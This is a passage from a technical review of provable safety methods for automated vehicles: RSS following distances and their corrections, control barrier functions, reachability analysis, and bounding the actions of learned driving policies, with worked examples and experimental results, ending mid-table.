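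A monitor detects when the proof stops applying to a running system by comparing each step with the model. In one simulated test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after the proper response should have begun. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the collision that followed.

### When the ego vehicle has the better brakes

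The argument that the gap is smallest at the start or the end fails if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead vehicle. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) noticed this in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* when they modelled the rule with different braking strengths.

Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is following a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s². Both are travelling at 20 m/s when the lorry starts to brake, and the car holds its speed for a response time of one second. The car would stop after 45 m and the lorry after 50 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But if the car is 3 m behind, the gap is down to 1 m by the time it starts to brake, and the lorry has already slowed to 16 m/s. The car hits the lorry 0.3 seconds later, at a closing speed of almost 3 m/s, with both vehicles still moving at more than 14 m/s. The formula misses this collision because it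 compares only stopping distances, which put the car 8 m behind the lorry at rest even though it would have to pass through the lorry's rear end on the way.

Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, give the corrected distance. If the ego vehicle brakes at $b_e$ and the lead vehicle at a lower rate $b_f$, it is

$$d = (v - v_f)\rho + \frac{(a + b_f)\rho^2}{2} + \frac{\left(v - v_f + (a + b_f)\rho\right)^2}{2(b_e - b_f)} .$$

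The first two terms are the gap lost during the response time. The third is the gap lost while the ego vehicle's stronger braking removes the remaining difference in speed. For the car and the lorry, the formula gives 4 m.

The correction applies when the ego vehicle is faster than the lead vehicle at the end of the response time but would still stop first. If the lead vehicle stops first, the original formula is correct. Koopman and colleagues left out the condition that the ego vehicle stops first, which made some of their distances longer than necessary. In one example with a two-second response time, Sidorenko and colleagues calculate a safe distance of 32.2 m, compared with 38.2 m under Koopman and colleagues' correction.

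The error does not refute the original theorem, which assumes that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$. The proof by Strauss and Mitsch makes the same assumption, so it does not cover the lorry either. But a designer trying to shorten the gap may enter more "realistic" values, such as strong brakes for a new automated car and weak ones for the lorry ahead, and keep using the formula when it no longer holds.

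Sidorenko and colleagues also offer a safer way to shorten the gap. RSS assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates throughout the response time, but a designer who knows the controller may be able to rule that out. Any function that never falls below the controller's actual acceleration gives a valid distance, and the closer it is to the actual acceleration, the shorter the distance. If the controller in the table above never accelerates during the response time, its safe distance at 30 m/s falls from 79 m to 71 m. This could help with learned controllers, since a designer may be able to cap a network's output without being able to analyse the network.

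### Friction, slope and measurement error

The formula treats the braking rates as known constants, but Koopman and colleagues explain why they are neither known nor constant. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed co-author Weast, so the critics had an interest in RSS succeeding.

Stopping distance depends on slope as well as grip. On a 10% descent, gravity reduces the vehicle's maximum deceleration by about 1 m/s², so on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 the vehicle cannot stop. Two vehicles on the same road may also have different grip, for example if the lead vehicle brakes on cleared tracks in the snow while the ego vehicle is slightly to one side, on ice. The lead vehicle's deceleration also has no firm upper limit. Koopman and colleagues point out that some tyres have a friction coefficient above 1, and that a vehicle can stop faster than any brakes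 allow if it hits a fallen boulder.

Sensor errors cause errors in the calculated safe distance. At 30 m/s, a controller that overestimates the lead vehicle's speed by 1 m/s calculates a distance almost 4 m too short. If it underestimates its own speed by 1 m/s, the distance is about 8 m too short. Filtering reduces such errors, but Koopman and colleagues note that a run of bad measurements always has some probability, which a proof that assumes exact speeds does not account for.

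They also list manoeuvres that break the assumptions, such as a lead vehicle swerving at the last moment around something much slower. If the lead vehicle swerves around a stationary car while the ego vehicle is following at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 135 m but has little more than 79 m. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it within 75 m, so the reserve built into $b_{\min}$ can prevent a collision on a dry road.

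A vehicle could instead adjust the braking rate to the road. *VLM-CASE* (2026) sets the ego vehicle's assumed braking rate to the friction coefficient times gravity, up to the mechanical limit of the brakes, and adds an extra distance that grows with speed and poor visibility. It relies on a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text together. With the values used in the table, a friction coefficient of 0.1, as on ice, raises the safe distance at 15 m/s from 26 m to 124 m. If the system mistakes the ice for dry asphalt with a coefficient of 0.8, the calculated distance drops to 10 m. Adapting the formula makes it less wasteful, but also makes safety depend on a judgement that the proof does not cover.

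### The cost of caution

A designer could choose values so pessimistic that real conditions are almost never worse. Koopman and colleagues calculate that, for two vehicles at 25 m/s, with the ego vehicle on ice and the lead vehicle on a good surface, the safe distance would be more than half a kilometre. They doubt that other drivers would tolerate such gaps on a warm summer day.

Even moderate parameter values reduce the capacity of a road. If every vehicle is 5 m long and keeps the 79 m from the table, a lane at 30 m/s carries about 1,280 vehicles an hour, compared with about 1,830 at a headway of 1.8 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the lead vehicle may brake infinitely hard and the ego vehicle must treat it as a stationary obstacle. The lane would then carry about 770 vehicles an hour. They conclude that regulators should set the values, because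 choosing them means deciding what road users may expect of one another.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a vehicle may operate into many small sets, such as dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, or steep road with possible ice. Each set has its own limits and its own proof, and the vehicle switches between sets as conditions change. For example, it could switch to a set with more cautious limits before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it hasn't detected ice. This allows short following distances on good roads, but if the vehicle selects the wrong set, the proof doesn't apply to the actual conditions. They acknowledge that this uncertainty remains but argue that it is easier to handle in this form, and they leave the mathematics of switching for future work.

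### Not causing a crash and not being in one

RSS guarantees that a vehicle will not cause an accident, given the assumed limits on what others do, but the vehicle can still be involved in one. Like Goodall's boxed-in car at the traffic signal, a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them steers into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that forbidding such situations would mean staying in the car park.

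When another car cuts in, the ego vehicle can meet one of the two goals without meeting the other. Suppose the car moves into the ego vehicle's lane 10 m ahead, with both travelling at 15 m/s. The following distance was already too short while the cars were in separate lanes, so the lateral distance is the last to become unsafe. The basic rule therefore requires the other driver to stop moving sideways, but doesn't require the ego vehicle to brake. To address this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require the ego vehicle to take evasive action if the other vehicle fails to respond properly, provided it can do so without breaching its duties towards everyone else. Here, braking at 4 m/s² for a little under a second would restore a safe distance if the other car keeps its speed.

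This duty is weaker than the rest of RSS, because the ego vehicle plans its evasion assuming that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration. If the driver who cut in then brakes hard, the vehicles may collide, and that driver would still be responsible under RSS.

Hasuo considers the distinction useful in practice because manufacturers want to know where their liability ends. He reported in 2022 that contributors to several standards were advocating RSS for this reason, most notably in the work towards IEEE 2846. However, a low rate of blame is reassuring to passengers and other road users only if crashes are also rare, and the proofs do not show how often other people break the assumptions.

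Researchers also use RSS to assess driving systems after the fact. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to systems that run part of their computation outside the vehicle. Any transmission delay adds to the response time, and with the values in the table, each additional 0.1 seconds lengthens the safe distance at 30 m/s by almost 5 m.

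### Safe distances for a vehicle that can swerve

The RSS following distance assumes that the ego vehicle can only brake. In *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki calculate how closely it may follow if it can also change lanes. Their vehicle steers along one circular arc and then an opposite one until it is parallel to the road again, without braking. This swerve has an exact formula, unlike the best possible one, and its length is an upper limit on what the best one would need. The calculation accounts for the extra space the car's corners sweep out as it turns.

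The lead vehicle may also be the one that swerves, in which case the ego vehicle brakes until the other has left the lane. De Iaco and colleagues prove a safe distance for both cases and take the larger. At 15 m/s, this distance is 28 to 64% shorter than the RSS braking distance, depending on the lead vehicle's speed, and at 20 m/s it is 65 to 79% shorter. Above about 8 m/s, swerving around a stationary obstacle needs less room than braking.

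These savings depend on very gentle braking of 2 m/s². With both vehicles at 20 m/s and the other values that De Iaco and colleagues use, the RSS distance is 79 m. Braking at 4 m/s² would cut it by about 65%, to 28 m, without any swerve. The gentle braking also explains why swerving becomes better than braking at a much lower speed here than in the earlier estimates.

The swerve geometry was tested against a more detailed simulation that includes tyre forces. When both models kept to the same comfort limits, their swerve lengths differed by 0.7 to 7.7% at speeds up to 15 m/s. The geometry was not tested on a real car.

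The shorter swerve distance is valid only while the next lane or the shoulder is free. If another car pulls alongside an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, the gap ahead may be about 50 m shorter than the braking rule allows. A controller that uses swerve distances therefore has to track the space beside the vehicle as carefully as the gap ahead, and drop back before that space fills.

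## Barrier functions and reachable sets

RSS leaves a controller free until it loses the safe distance, then requires it to brake. Control theory has a more gradual way to turn a safe region into a limit on the next action. A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

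$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the chosen action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. A common choice is $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$, with a positive constant $\kappa$. Well inside the region, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a vehicle that starts inside stays inside.

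Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied this to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind slower traffic. They start from the 1.8-second headway rule, which gives $h = D - 1.8v$ for a gap $D$ and a speed $v$. If the lead vehicle travels at a steady $v_f$ and the ego vehicle accelerates at $a$, then $\dot h = v_f - v - 1.8a$, and the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

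$$a \le \frac{v_f - v + \kappa h}{1.8}.$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, with $\kappa$ = 1 per second. The car may accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s² when the gap is 60 m, but must brake at 2.8 m/s² or harder when the gap is 54 m.

The controller applies the limit by solving a small optimisation problem at every time step:

$$\min_a \; (a - a_{\text{desired}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha(h).$$

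If a policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 60 m, the car accelerates at 0.6 m/s². If the policy outputs gentle braking, the car applies it unchanged. When the action includes both steering and acceleration, the optimiser computes the permitted combination closest to the desired one. For many vehicle models this is a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), which a computer can solve in real time. Ames and colleagues add the driver's chosen speed as a soft requirement, which the optimiser may miss with a penalty, while the barrier condition always has to hold.

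### When the brakes are not strong enough

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s moves into the lane 54 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. The headway is exactly 1.8 seconds, so $h = 0$ and the state counts as safe. But the condition requires $a \le -20/1.8$, or braking at about 11 m/s², which is more than tyres usually provide. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the optimisation problem has no solution. Yet braking at 8 m/s² would close the gap by only $20^2/(2 \times 8)$ = 25 m before the car matched the speed of the vehicle ahead, leaving 29 m between them.

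The function $h$ measures the present headway but does not account for how long the car will take to slow down. The gap is shrinking by 20 m per second. Even full braking, at 8 m/s², reduces the required gap by only 14.4 m per second, so $h$ initially falls whatever the controller does. Under full braking, it drops to about −2 m after 0.7 seconds and returns to zero after 1.4 seconds. The car breaks the headway rule briefly and slightly, without putting anyone in danger.

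The same flaw is dangerous when braking is weaker. Ames and colleagues limit braking to a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 m/s², for comfort. At that rate the car needs 82 m to match the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car would start from a state that counts as safe and hit that vehicle at a closing speed of almost 12 m/s.

The choice of $\kappa$ can hide the flaw. If the slow vehicle has been in view for a long time and $\kappa$ is 1 per second, the car has to start braking at 74 m and never needs more than about 5.3 m/s² of braking. With $\kappa$ at 5 per second, it can wait until 58 m but then needs up to 8.4 m/s². A designer who tests only long approaches with a small $\kappa$ might not find the problem until another vehicle cuts in.

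### Building the braking distance into the barrier

One repair is to require that the car can keep its headway throughout a full braking manoeuvre. For a lead vehicle at steady speed and a braking limit $b$, the formulas in Ames and colleagues' appendix give

$$h = D - 1.8v - \frac{(v - v_f - 1.8b)^2}{2b}$$

whenever the closing speed exceeds $1.8b$. Below that speed the last term drops out. In the example the last term is about 2 m, exactly the amount by which the headway fell short, so the car needs 56 m. Braking at $b$ now keeps $h$ constant, so a permitted action exists everywhere in the safe region. The limit also tightens gradually. With $\kappa$ = 1 the car may hold 30 m/s at 76 m, must brake at 4 m/s² at 66 m and must brake at the full 8 m/s² at 56 m.

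A simpler version subtracts the whole distance needed to match speeds, 25 m, from the original $h$. It is more cautious than necessary because it reserves a 54 m headway for a car that will need only 18 m once it has slowed to 10 m/s. The table shows the gap each requirement implies, assuming no response time.

| Requirement at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 10 m/s | Lead keeps its speed | Lead may brake at 8 m/s² |
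|---|---|---|
| No contact | 25 m | 50 m |
| 1.8 s headway at this moment | 54 m | 54 m |
| 1.8 s headway throughout full braking | 56 m | 63 m |
| Simpler, more cautious version | 79 m | 104 m |

Ames and colleagues simulated a car starting at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s. With the original barrier function, the car kept the required headway but exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration and braking. With either revised version, it braked earlier and stayed within all the limits. The more cautious version left a larger gap.

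The same idea gives a limit on steering. A car drifting outwards needs enough room to cancel its sideways speed before it reaches the edge of the lane. Ames and colleagues let the car's centre move up to 0.9 m from the middle of the lane and cap sideways acceleration at 0.3 g. A car 0.4 m off centre may then drift outwards at no more than about 1.7 m/s. Their simulated car stayed within both limits on a curved road at almost 28 m/s. Combining the two systems matters because braking and steering share the tyres' grip, but they leave this to later work.

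Beaver (2024), in *Optimal Control Barrier Functions*, derives the barrier that leaves the controller as much choice as possible within its limits. For a vehicle that only has to avoid contact and can brake at a constant $b$, this means keeping the closing speed below $\sqrt{2bD}$, where $D$ is the remaining gap. The controller can do anything its brakes and engine allow until it reaches that boundary, and must then brake fully. Beaver also points out that although the controller evaluates such a barrier only for the present moment, the barrier contains an implicit forecast of how everything else will move. The table's two columns show how much depends on that forecast.

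### When rain lowers the braking limit

If rain cuts the available braking from 8 to 5 m/s², the minimum safe distance in the example rises from 56 m to 66 m. At the same vehicle speeds, a car at 60 m is inside the safe region on a dry road but outside it on a wet one.

Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems*, address such changes for a barrier on the gap itself, $h = D - D_{\min}$. The rate at which a gap closes depends on the two speeds, not on the acceleration chosen now, so the basic condition puts no limit on the action. A high-order barrier solves this by applying the condition twice. With a constant $p$ in both steps, the limit is

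$$a \le 2p(v_f - v) + p^2 h.$$

The constant $p$ determines how early the car brakes. When the car closes at 20 m/s with $p$ = 1 per second, it has to start braking 40 m before the minimum gap and decelerate at up to 7.4 m/s². With $p$ = 0.5, it starts 80 m before and needs at most 3.7 m/s². The larger value works on a dry road, but the optimiser would have no solution on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s². The smaller value makes the car brake earlier than necessary when the road is dry.

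Xiao and colleagues therefore let the optimiser vary this parameter while the car is driving. Their simulated car starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a vehicle travelling at about 14 m/s, and has a target speed of 24 m/s. Once the barrier begins to restrict the car, the braking limit falls steadily from 0.37 g to 0.2 g, as it might if the tyres slipped. With the fixed barrier, the optimisation problem soon has no solution, but with the adaptive barrier it always has one. Each step takes less than 0.01 seconds on a desktop computer.

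The simulated controller had access to its current braking limit, whereas a real one would have to estimate it. Also, no adjustment can make up for missing grip. A car closing at 10 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² uses up 25 m of the gap before it stops closing, so if the braking limit drops to 2 m/s² when only 20 m remain above the minimum gap, the car will violate the constraint.

### Predicting the emergency manoeuvre

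Formulas for the braking distance exist only for simple vehicle models. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues, 2024) replaces the formula with a short simulation. At each step the controller predicts how much $h$ would change if it began an emergency manoeuvre now, and adds that change to $h$ to get a new barrier. In the 54 m example, simulating full braking gives the same 2 m drop as the formula, so the new barrier is −2 m and the state correctly counts as unsafe. The simulation could also include air resistance or brakes that respond slowly. One of the paper's examples uses this method to keep an aircraft from stalling.

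The limit on the next action has to account for how that action changes the prediction. The condition that Mesbah and colleagues give omits part of this effect. For $h = D - 1.8v$, it still requires full braking at the boundary. If it were applied to the gap alone, it would not restrict acceleration, for the same reason that the basic condition does not.

Backup barriers account for the limits on a vehicle's braking and steering. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that the designer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, and a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still clear of traffic. A state counts as safe if the manoeuvre leads from there into the known set without a collision. Since the vehicle can actually perform the manoeuvre, a permitted action always exists. However, the method can rule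 out states from which a different manoeuvre would avoid a collision. For a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead, a backup that only brakes needs 56 m and rules the state out, even though the ideal swerve calculated earlier needs only 27 m.

### Working backwards from the collision

Reachability analysis does not need a backup manoeuvre chosen in advance. It starts from the states in which a collision has happened and works backwards to find every state from which the vehicle cannot prevent one. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance to a collision in state $s$, negative once the vehicles overlap. The value function is the smallest distance that will occur if the controller acts as well as possible from now on:

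$$V(s) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \ldots} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(s_t).$$

If $V(s)$ is negative, $s$ is an inevitable collision state. The computer finds $V$ by setting it equal to $\ell$ everywhere and then applying

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s), \; \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$

until the values stop changing. The safe action set defined earlier then consists of the actions $a$ for which $V(f(s,a)) \ge 0$.

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle that can brake at 5 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 5 m/s², and chooses again every second. For the state 20 m away at 15 m/s, the value starts at 20. One pass of the calculation lowers it to 7.5 m, the distance left after a second of braking. The next pass lowers it to zero, and the third to −2.5, because the car needs 22.5 m to stop. Further passes change nothing. The finished table, in metres, is:

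| Speed | 5 m away | 10 m away | 15 m away | 20 m away | 25 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 m/s | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 15 m/s | −17.5 | −12.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The controller can now check the options for a car 20 m away at 10 m/s. Holding speed brings the car to 10 m away at 10 m/s, where the value is zero, which is just safe. Accelerating brings it to 7.5 m away at 15 m/s, where the value is −15, which is unsafe. Braking is safe. If the car is instead 15 m away at 10 m/s, holding speed leads to a value of −5, so only braking is safe.

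If the calculation had stopped early, it would have marked the state at 20 m and 15 m/s as safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes the general effect that the safe set can only shrink as the calculation extends further into the future.

These analyses treat other road users as opponents. In *Emergency Collision Avoidance and Mitigation Using Model Predictive Control* (2022), the ego vehicle tries to avoid a collision while an obstacle vehicle tries to cause one. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) likewise counts a state as unsafe if some permitted behaviour by others leads to a collision despite the ego vehicle's best response. A state that passes is safe against any behaviour the model allows from others. But this worst-case assumption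 is as pessimistic as the one behind MPrISM and can cause the same kind of false alarm.

### Why the cost grows so steeply

The table above has 20 cells because it has two state variables with few values each. With 50 values for each variable, speed and distance need 2,500 cells. Each additional variable multiplies the total by 50, so adding the lead vehicle's speed raises it to 125,000, and six variables need more than 15 billion. Wang, Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables. One car moving in two dimensions already needs four (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), so adding a second car exceeds the limit unless the designer can simplify the problem.

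One example is a simulated car on a small race track. The car's state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate, and the grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. Halving the spacing in every dimension would multiply the number of points by 32 and the work by about 64, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. The computed safe region shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises.

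### Guarantees, speed and caution

Both methods are fast on the road. A barrier requires evaluating one formula or solving a small optimisation problem at each step, and reachability requires a lookup in a precomputed table. But the table is valid only for the braking limit $b$ and vehicle model used to compute it. When rain reduces grip, a barrier formula needs only a new value of $b$, whereas reachability needs another table or an extra state variable for grip.

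The barrier's guarantee depends on a proof that some available action always satisfies the condition, and there is no general method for finding such a function. For the race track, Wang, Cohen and colleagues built a high-order barrier without that proof, using the distance to the track edge and ignoring the limits on acceleration and turning. Its supposedly safe region included many states that the reachability calculation had marked as unsafe. The grid solution has errors too, but they shrink as the grid becomes finer. Since the car never exceeds 1.5 m/s on a track 6 m long, the comparison is stronger evidence about the mathematics than about how either method would perform at road speeds.

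An exact value function gives the largest possible safe region. As *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains, every other region in which a controller can stay safe forever lies inside it. This makes it the least cautious guarantee, but a controller that uses all of that freedom drives badly. In the example with vehicles at 30 and 10 m/s, a controller that steps in only at the boundary would wait until the gap was 25 m, then brake at 8 m/s². A delay of 0.1 seconds would use up 2 m of the gap and cause a collision at a closing speed of almost 6 m/s.

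*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) adds that switching between an ordinary controller and an emergency one at the boundary often produces jerky motion and leaves the vehicle vulnerable to small errors in $V$. It trains a neural network to approximate the value function and uses that approximation as a barrier, so that the limit tightens gradually. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* also learns an approximation instead of computing values on a grid. A learned approximation can handle more state variables, but if it is slightly wrong near the boundary, it no longer guarantees safety there.

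### When no safe action is left

A controller should test the state its next action leads to, because the current state may look safe when the next one is not. At 30 m/s, a car travels 3 m in a 0.1-second step. Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe a filter that runs this test and replaces any action that fails it with one from a fallback policy. If the vehicle starts in a state that the fallback can keep safe and the model is correct, the filter always has a safe action available.

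When the model is wrong, or another vehicle cuts in, the optimiser may find no action that satisfies the barrier condition. A collision may still be avoidable, as the 54 m example showed. The controller should then take the strongest avoiding action available, which in that example is full braking, rather than pass on the policy's original request.

Outside the safe region $h$ is negative, so the condition $\dot h \ge -\kappa h$ requires $h to rise, which helps the vehicle recover. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) proved that a vehicle pushed out of the region returns to it if its braking is unlimited, and stays close to it under a small continuing disturbance. In their simulation of an unexpected slope, the gap fell short of the required headway by at most about 0.35 m. Some other barriers grow to infinity at the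 edge of the region and can't be used to guide a vehicle outside it.

When $V$ is negative because the calculation assumed the worst about another driver, the action with the highest value is still a sensible choice, since that driver may behave better. That action can be a bad choice if the collision really is inevitable. When $\ell$ measures only distance, $V$ does not account for impact speed, so in the earlier pedestrian example a controller that maximises $V$ may choose the failed swerve over braking and hitting the pedestrian at a lower speed. Once a collision is inevitable, the controller needs a different objective, such as the estimated injuries that Porav and Newman used to train their second policy.

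## Experiments that restrict a learned controller to safe actions

Braking formulas, barrier functions and reachability tables all produce a set of permitted actions for each state. A learned policy does not stay within that set by itself, because its neural network can output any value that its last layer allows, and its outputs are almost random at the start of training. Designers can compute the limits separately and enforce them both in training and on the road. How they enforce the limits affects how quickly the policy learns and what it learns.

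### A speed limit that depends on the gap

De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, derive such a limit for motorway driving. Their policy issues two commands, a target speed and a target position across the road, and simpler controllers steer and accelerate the car to match. If the lead vehicle is $D$ metres ahead and travels at $v_f$, the highest target speed allowed is

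$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_f^2 + 2b(D - D_0)},$$

where $b$ is the hardest braking available to both vehicles and $D_0$ is a reserve. The formula follows from requiring that, if both vehicles brake at $b$ until they stop, at least $D_0$ remains between them.

If the lead vehicle travels at 10 m/s, $b$ is 8 m/s² and the reserve is 5 m, the policy may set a speed of up to 22.4 m/s at a gap of 30 m, but only 13.4 m/s at 10 m. A target of 20 m/s is therefore within the limit at 30 m but far too fast at 10 m. Below 5 m, the limit is lower than the lead vehicle's speed, so the car has to fall back.

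These figures hold only if the car reacts instantly. If it is travelling at 22.4 m/s with a 30 m gap when the lead vehicle brakes fully, it needs 31 m to stop and the lead vehicle needs 6 m, which leaves the intended reserve of 5 m. At this speed, the reserve covers a delay of only 0.22 seconds. With a reaction time of half a second, the car travels another 11 m before braking and hits the stationary lead vehicle at about 10 m/s. For the same two speeds, RSS with the values used earlier would require a gap of 73 m.

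### How a limit reaches the policy

Some policies choose from a short list of actions, such as "brake", "hold speed" and "accelerate". A mask removes the unsafe actions, either before the policy chooses or after it has ranked the whole list. In the second case, the controller carries out the highest-ranked action that remains.

Masking can cause errors in algorithms that learn a value for each action, because they calculate an action's value partly from the highest action value in the next state. If the mask forbids "accelerate" in that next state, the car never tries it there, so experience never corrects the network's initial estimate of its value. If the estimate is too high, it inflates the value calculated for the preceding state. The algorithm avoids this error by taking the highest value among permitted actions only.

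Clipping is the simplest method for a continuous action. If the limit on acceleration is 0.5 m/s² and the policy outputs 2 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s². Projection, which the barrier controllers used, does the same for several commands at once by choosing the permitted combination nearest to the policy's output. De Cooman and colleagues note that the optimisation this requires may be too slow on a small computer.

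The learning algorithm can treat clipping as part of the environment. It then records the original output of 2 m/s² with the result of the clipped action. Since an output of 1 m/s² would have had the same result, there is no training signal to lower the output towards the limit.

Alternatively, the clip can be the last layer of the network, so that the algorithm records the acceleration the car carried out, 0.5 m/s². But training adjusts the network's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result. When the output before clipping is beyond the limit, a small change in it doesn't change the command, so the gradient is zero. Training on that state therefore doesn't move the output toward braking, even if braking would earn a much higher reward.

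A shield is a module outside the policy that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A shield that replaces them with a fixed fallback, such as hard braking, needs only a test for whether an action is safe, not a description of the safe set. The drawback is that a small change in the policy's output can cause a large change in the executed action. With the limit at 0.5 m/s², an output of 0.5 produces gentle acceleration and an output of 0.6 produces hard braking. If the learning algorithm records the proposed action, it learns that an output of 0.6 leads to braking, whereas recording the executed action teaches it what braking does but nothing directly about the rejected output.

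Building the limits into the policy avoids both the flat region and the jump. In De Cooman and colleagues' method, the network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula rescales it to the permitted interval. If the permitted accelerations run from −3.5 to 0.5 m/s², an output of 1 gives 0.5 m/s² and an output of 0 gives −1.5 m/s². Each output now gives a different command, and every command is safe under the assumptions. The algorithm records the network's original output and treats the rescaling as part of the environment.

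With this formula, the same output gives different commands in different states. If the upper limit rises to 2.5 m/s², an output of 0 gives −0.5 m/s² instead. A second version therefore always maps one output to the same command, for example 0 to "no acceleration", and scales the outputs above and below it separately. This works only if that command is permitted in every state, and "no acceleration" is not permitted when the car has to brake.

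Reinforcement learning algorithms explore new actions by adding random noise to the policy's output, and noise added after the limits could push a command outside them. De Cooman and colleagues draw the noisy output from a bell curve cut off at −1 and 1, so the bounds also hold during exploration.

Brosowsky, in *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, makes the stretching part of the network itself. The last layer of his design, ConstraintNet, computes a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and outputs

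$$a = w\,a_{\min} + (1 - w)\,a_{\max}.$$

For a single command, this is the same mapping as linear stretching. It differs in training, where the algorithm records the actual acceleration and gradients pass through the layer without vanishing abruptly at the limits. The network also receives the limits as inputs.

When the controller outputs several commands, ConstraintNet takes a weighted average of the corners of the permitted region, so the output cannot leave the region as long as it has no dents or holes. This is much faster than projection. Brosowsky timed both methods on a task unrelated to driving, locating the nose in about 20,000 photographs of faces. With the answer confined to a triangle, ConstraintNet took 34 seconds and projection took 296, compared with 33 for an ordinary network.

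### Bounds on a simulated motorway

De Cooman and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated three-lane motorway with a speed limit of 30 m/s. For each possible position across the road, they applied the braking requirement to every visible vehicle there, ahead or behind. This stopped the policy from moving into a lane too close in front of a faster vehicle. The speed bound considered only vehicles ahead, so it did not prevent hard braking in front of a close follower.

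The researchers trained two policies with bounds, one for each stretching formula, and one without bounds. All three learned from penalties for following too closely, driving slowly, straying from the lane centre, failing to keep right and colliding. The researchers trained each policy ten times from different random starting points. At intervals, they ran five test episodes of up to 5,000 time steps each, which ended early if the car crashed.

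The policies with bounds never crashed, even in the first tests, when they had learned almost nothing. Those without bounds crashed often at first and never completely stopped crashing. Performance levelled off after about 200,000 training steps with bounds and about 800,000 without them, and even the best policies without bounds never performed as well as those with bounds.

Learning was probably faster because a car that does not crash spends its training time in traffic. De Cooman and colleagues also tried bounds on two standard test problems, where they did not always speed up learning. In the pendulum-balancing task, bounds that helped to steady the pendulum improved the early scores but did not shorten training. Bounds that kept it away from one side slightly lowered the final score, because they ruled out some of the quickest ways to swing it up. In the spacecraft-landing task, bounds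 reduced crashes without eliminating them, and two of the three stretching formulas tested shortened training. The fourfold gain on the motorway may therefore have occurred because much of that task is learning not to crash.

Ford funded most of the work and employed Ortseifen, and the team applied for a patent on the driving application. The motorway simulator is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to reproduce.

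### Car-following with limits derived from RSS

Brosowsky's 2023 Karlsruhe doctoral thesis compares several ways of imposing the same limit. His policy sets the acceleration ten times a second, and the goal is to stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

The limit starts from the RSS following distance but tightens before the car reaches it. At each step, Brosowsky supposes that the lead vehicle brakes fully at 8 m/s². He then finds the highest acceleration from which the car could still stop in time by increasing its braking gradually, at 6 m/s³, up to 7 m/s². With both vehicles at 20 m/s, his formulas give these limits:

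| Gap | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 44 m | 3 m/s² |
| 39 m | 2 m/s² |
| 31 m | 0 |
| 21 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| 18 m or less | −7 m/s² |

At the intended gap of 40 m, the safety limit leaves the policy plenty of freedom. A separate comfort rule, taken from an industry standard, normally limits braking to 3.5 m/s² at this speed. Below 21 m, the safety limit overrides that rule and leaves the policy only one permitted action. This is much smoother than the original RSS response, which requires no braking at 19 m and full braking at 18 m.

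Brosowsky trained four types of policy: one unconstrained, one with clipping outside the network, one with clipping as the last layer (the same as projection for a single command), and ConstraintNet. He trained each type from six random starting points for a million steps, or about 28 hours of simulated driving. He tested each of the six resulting controllers per type on 100 episodes of up to five minutes. The table shows the averages and standard deviations across the six.

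| Policy | Episodes ending in a crash | Average error in the two-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 7 ± 11% | 1.29 ± 0.49 s |
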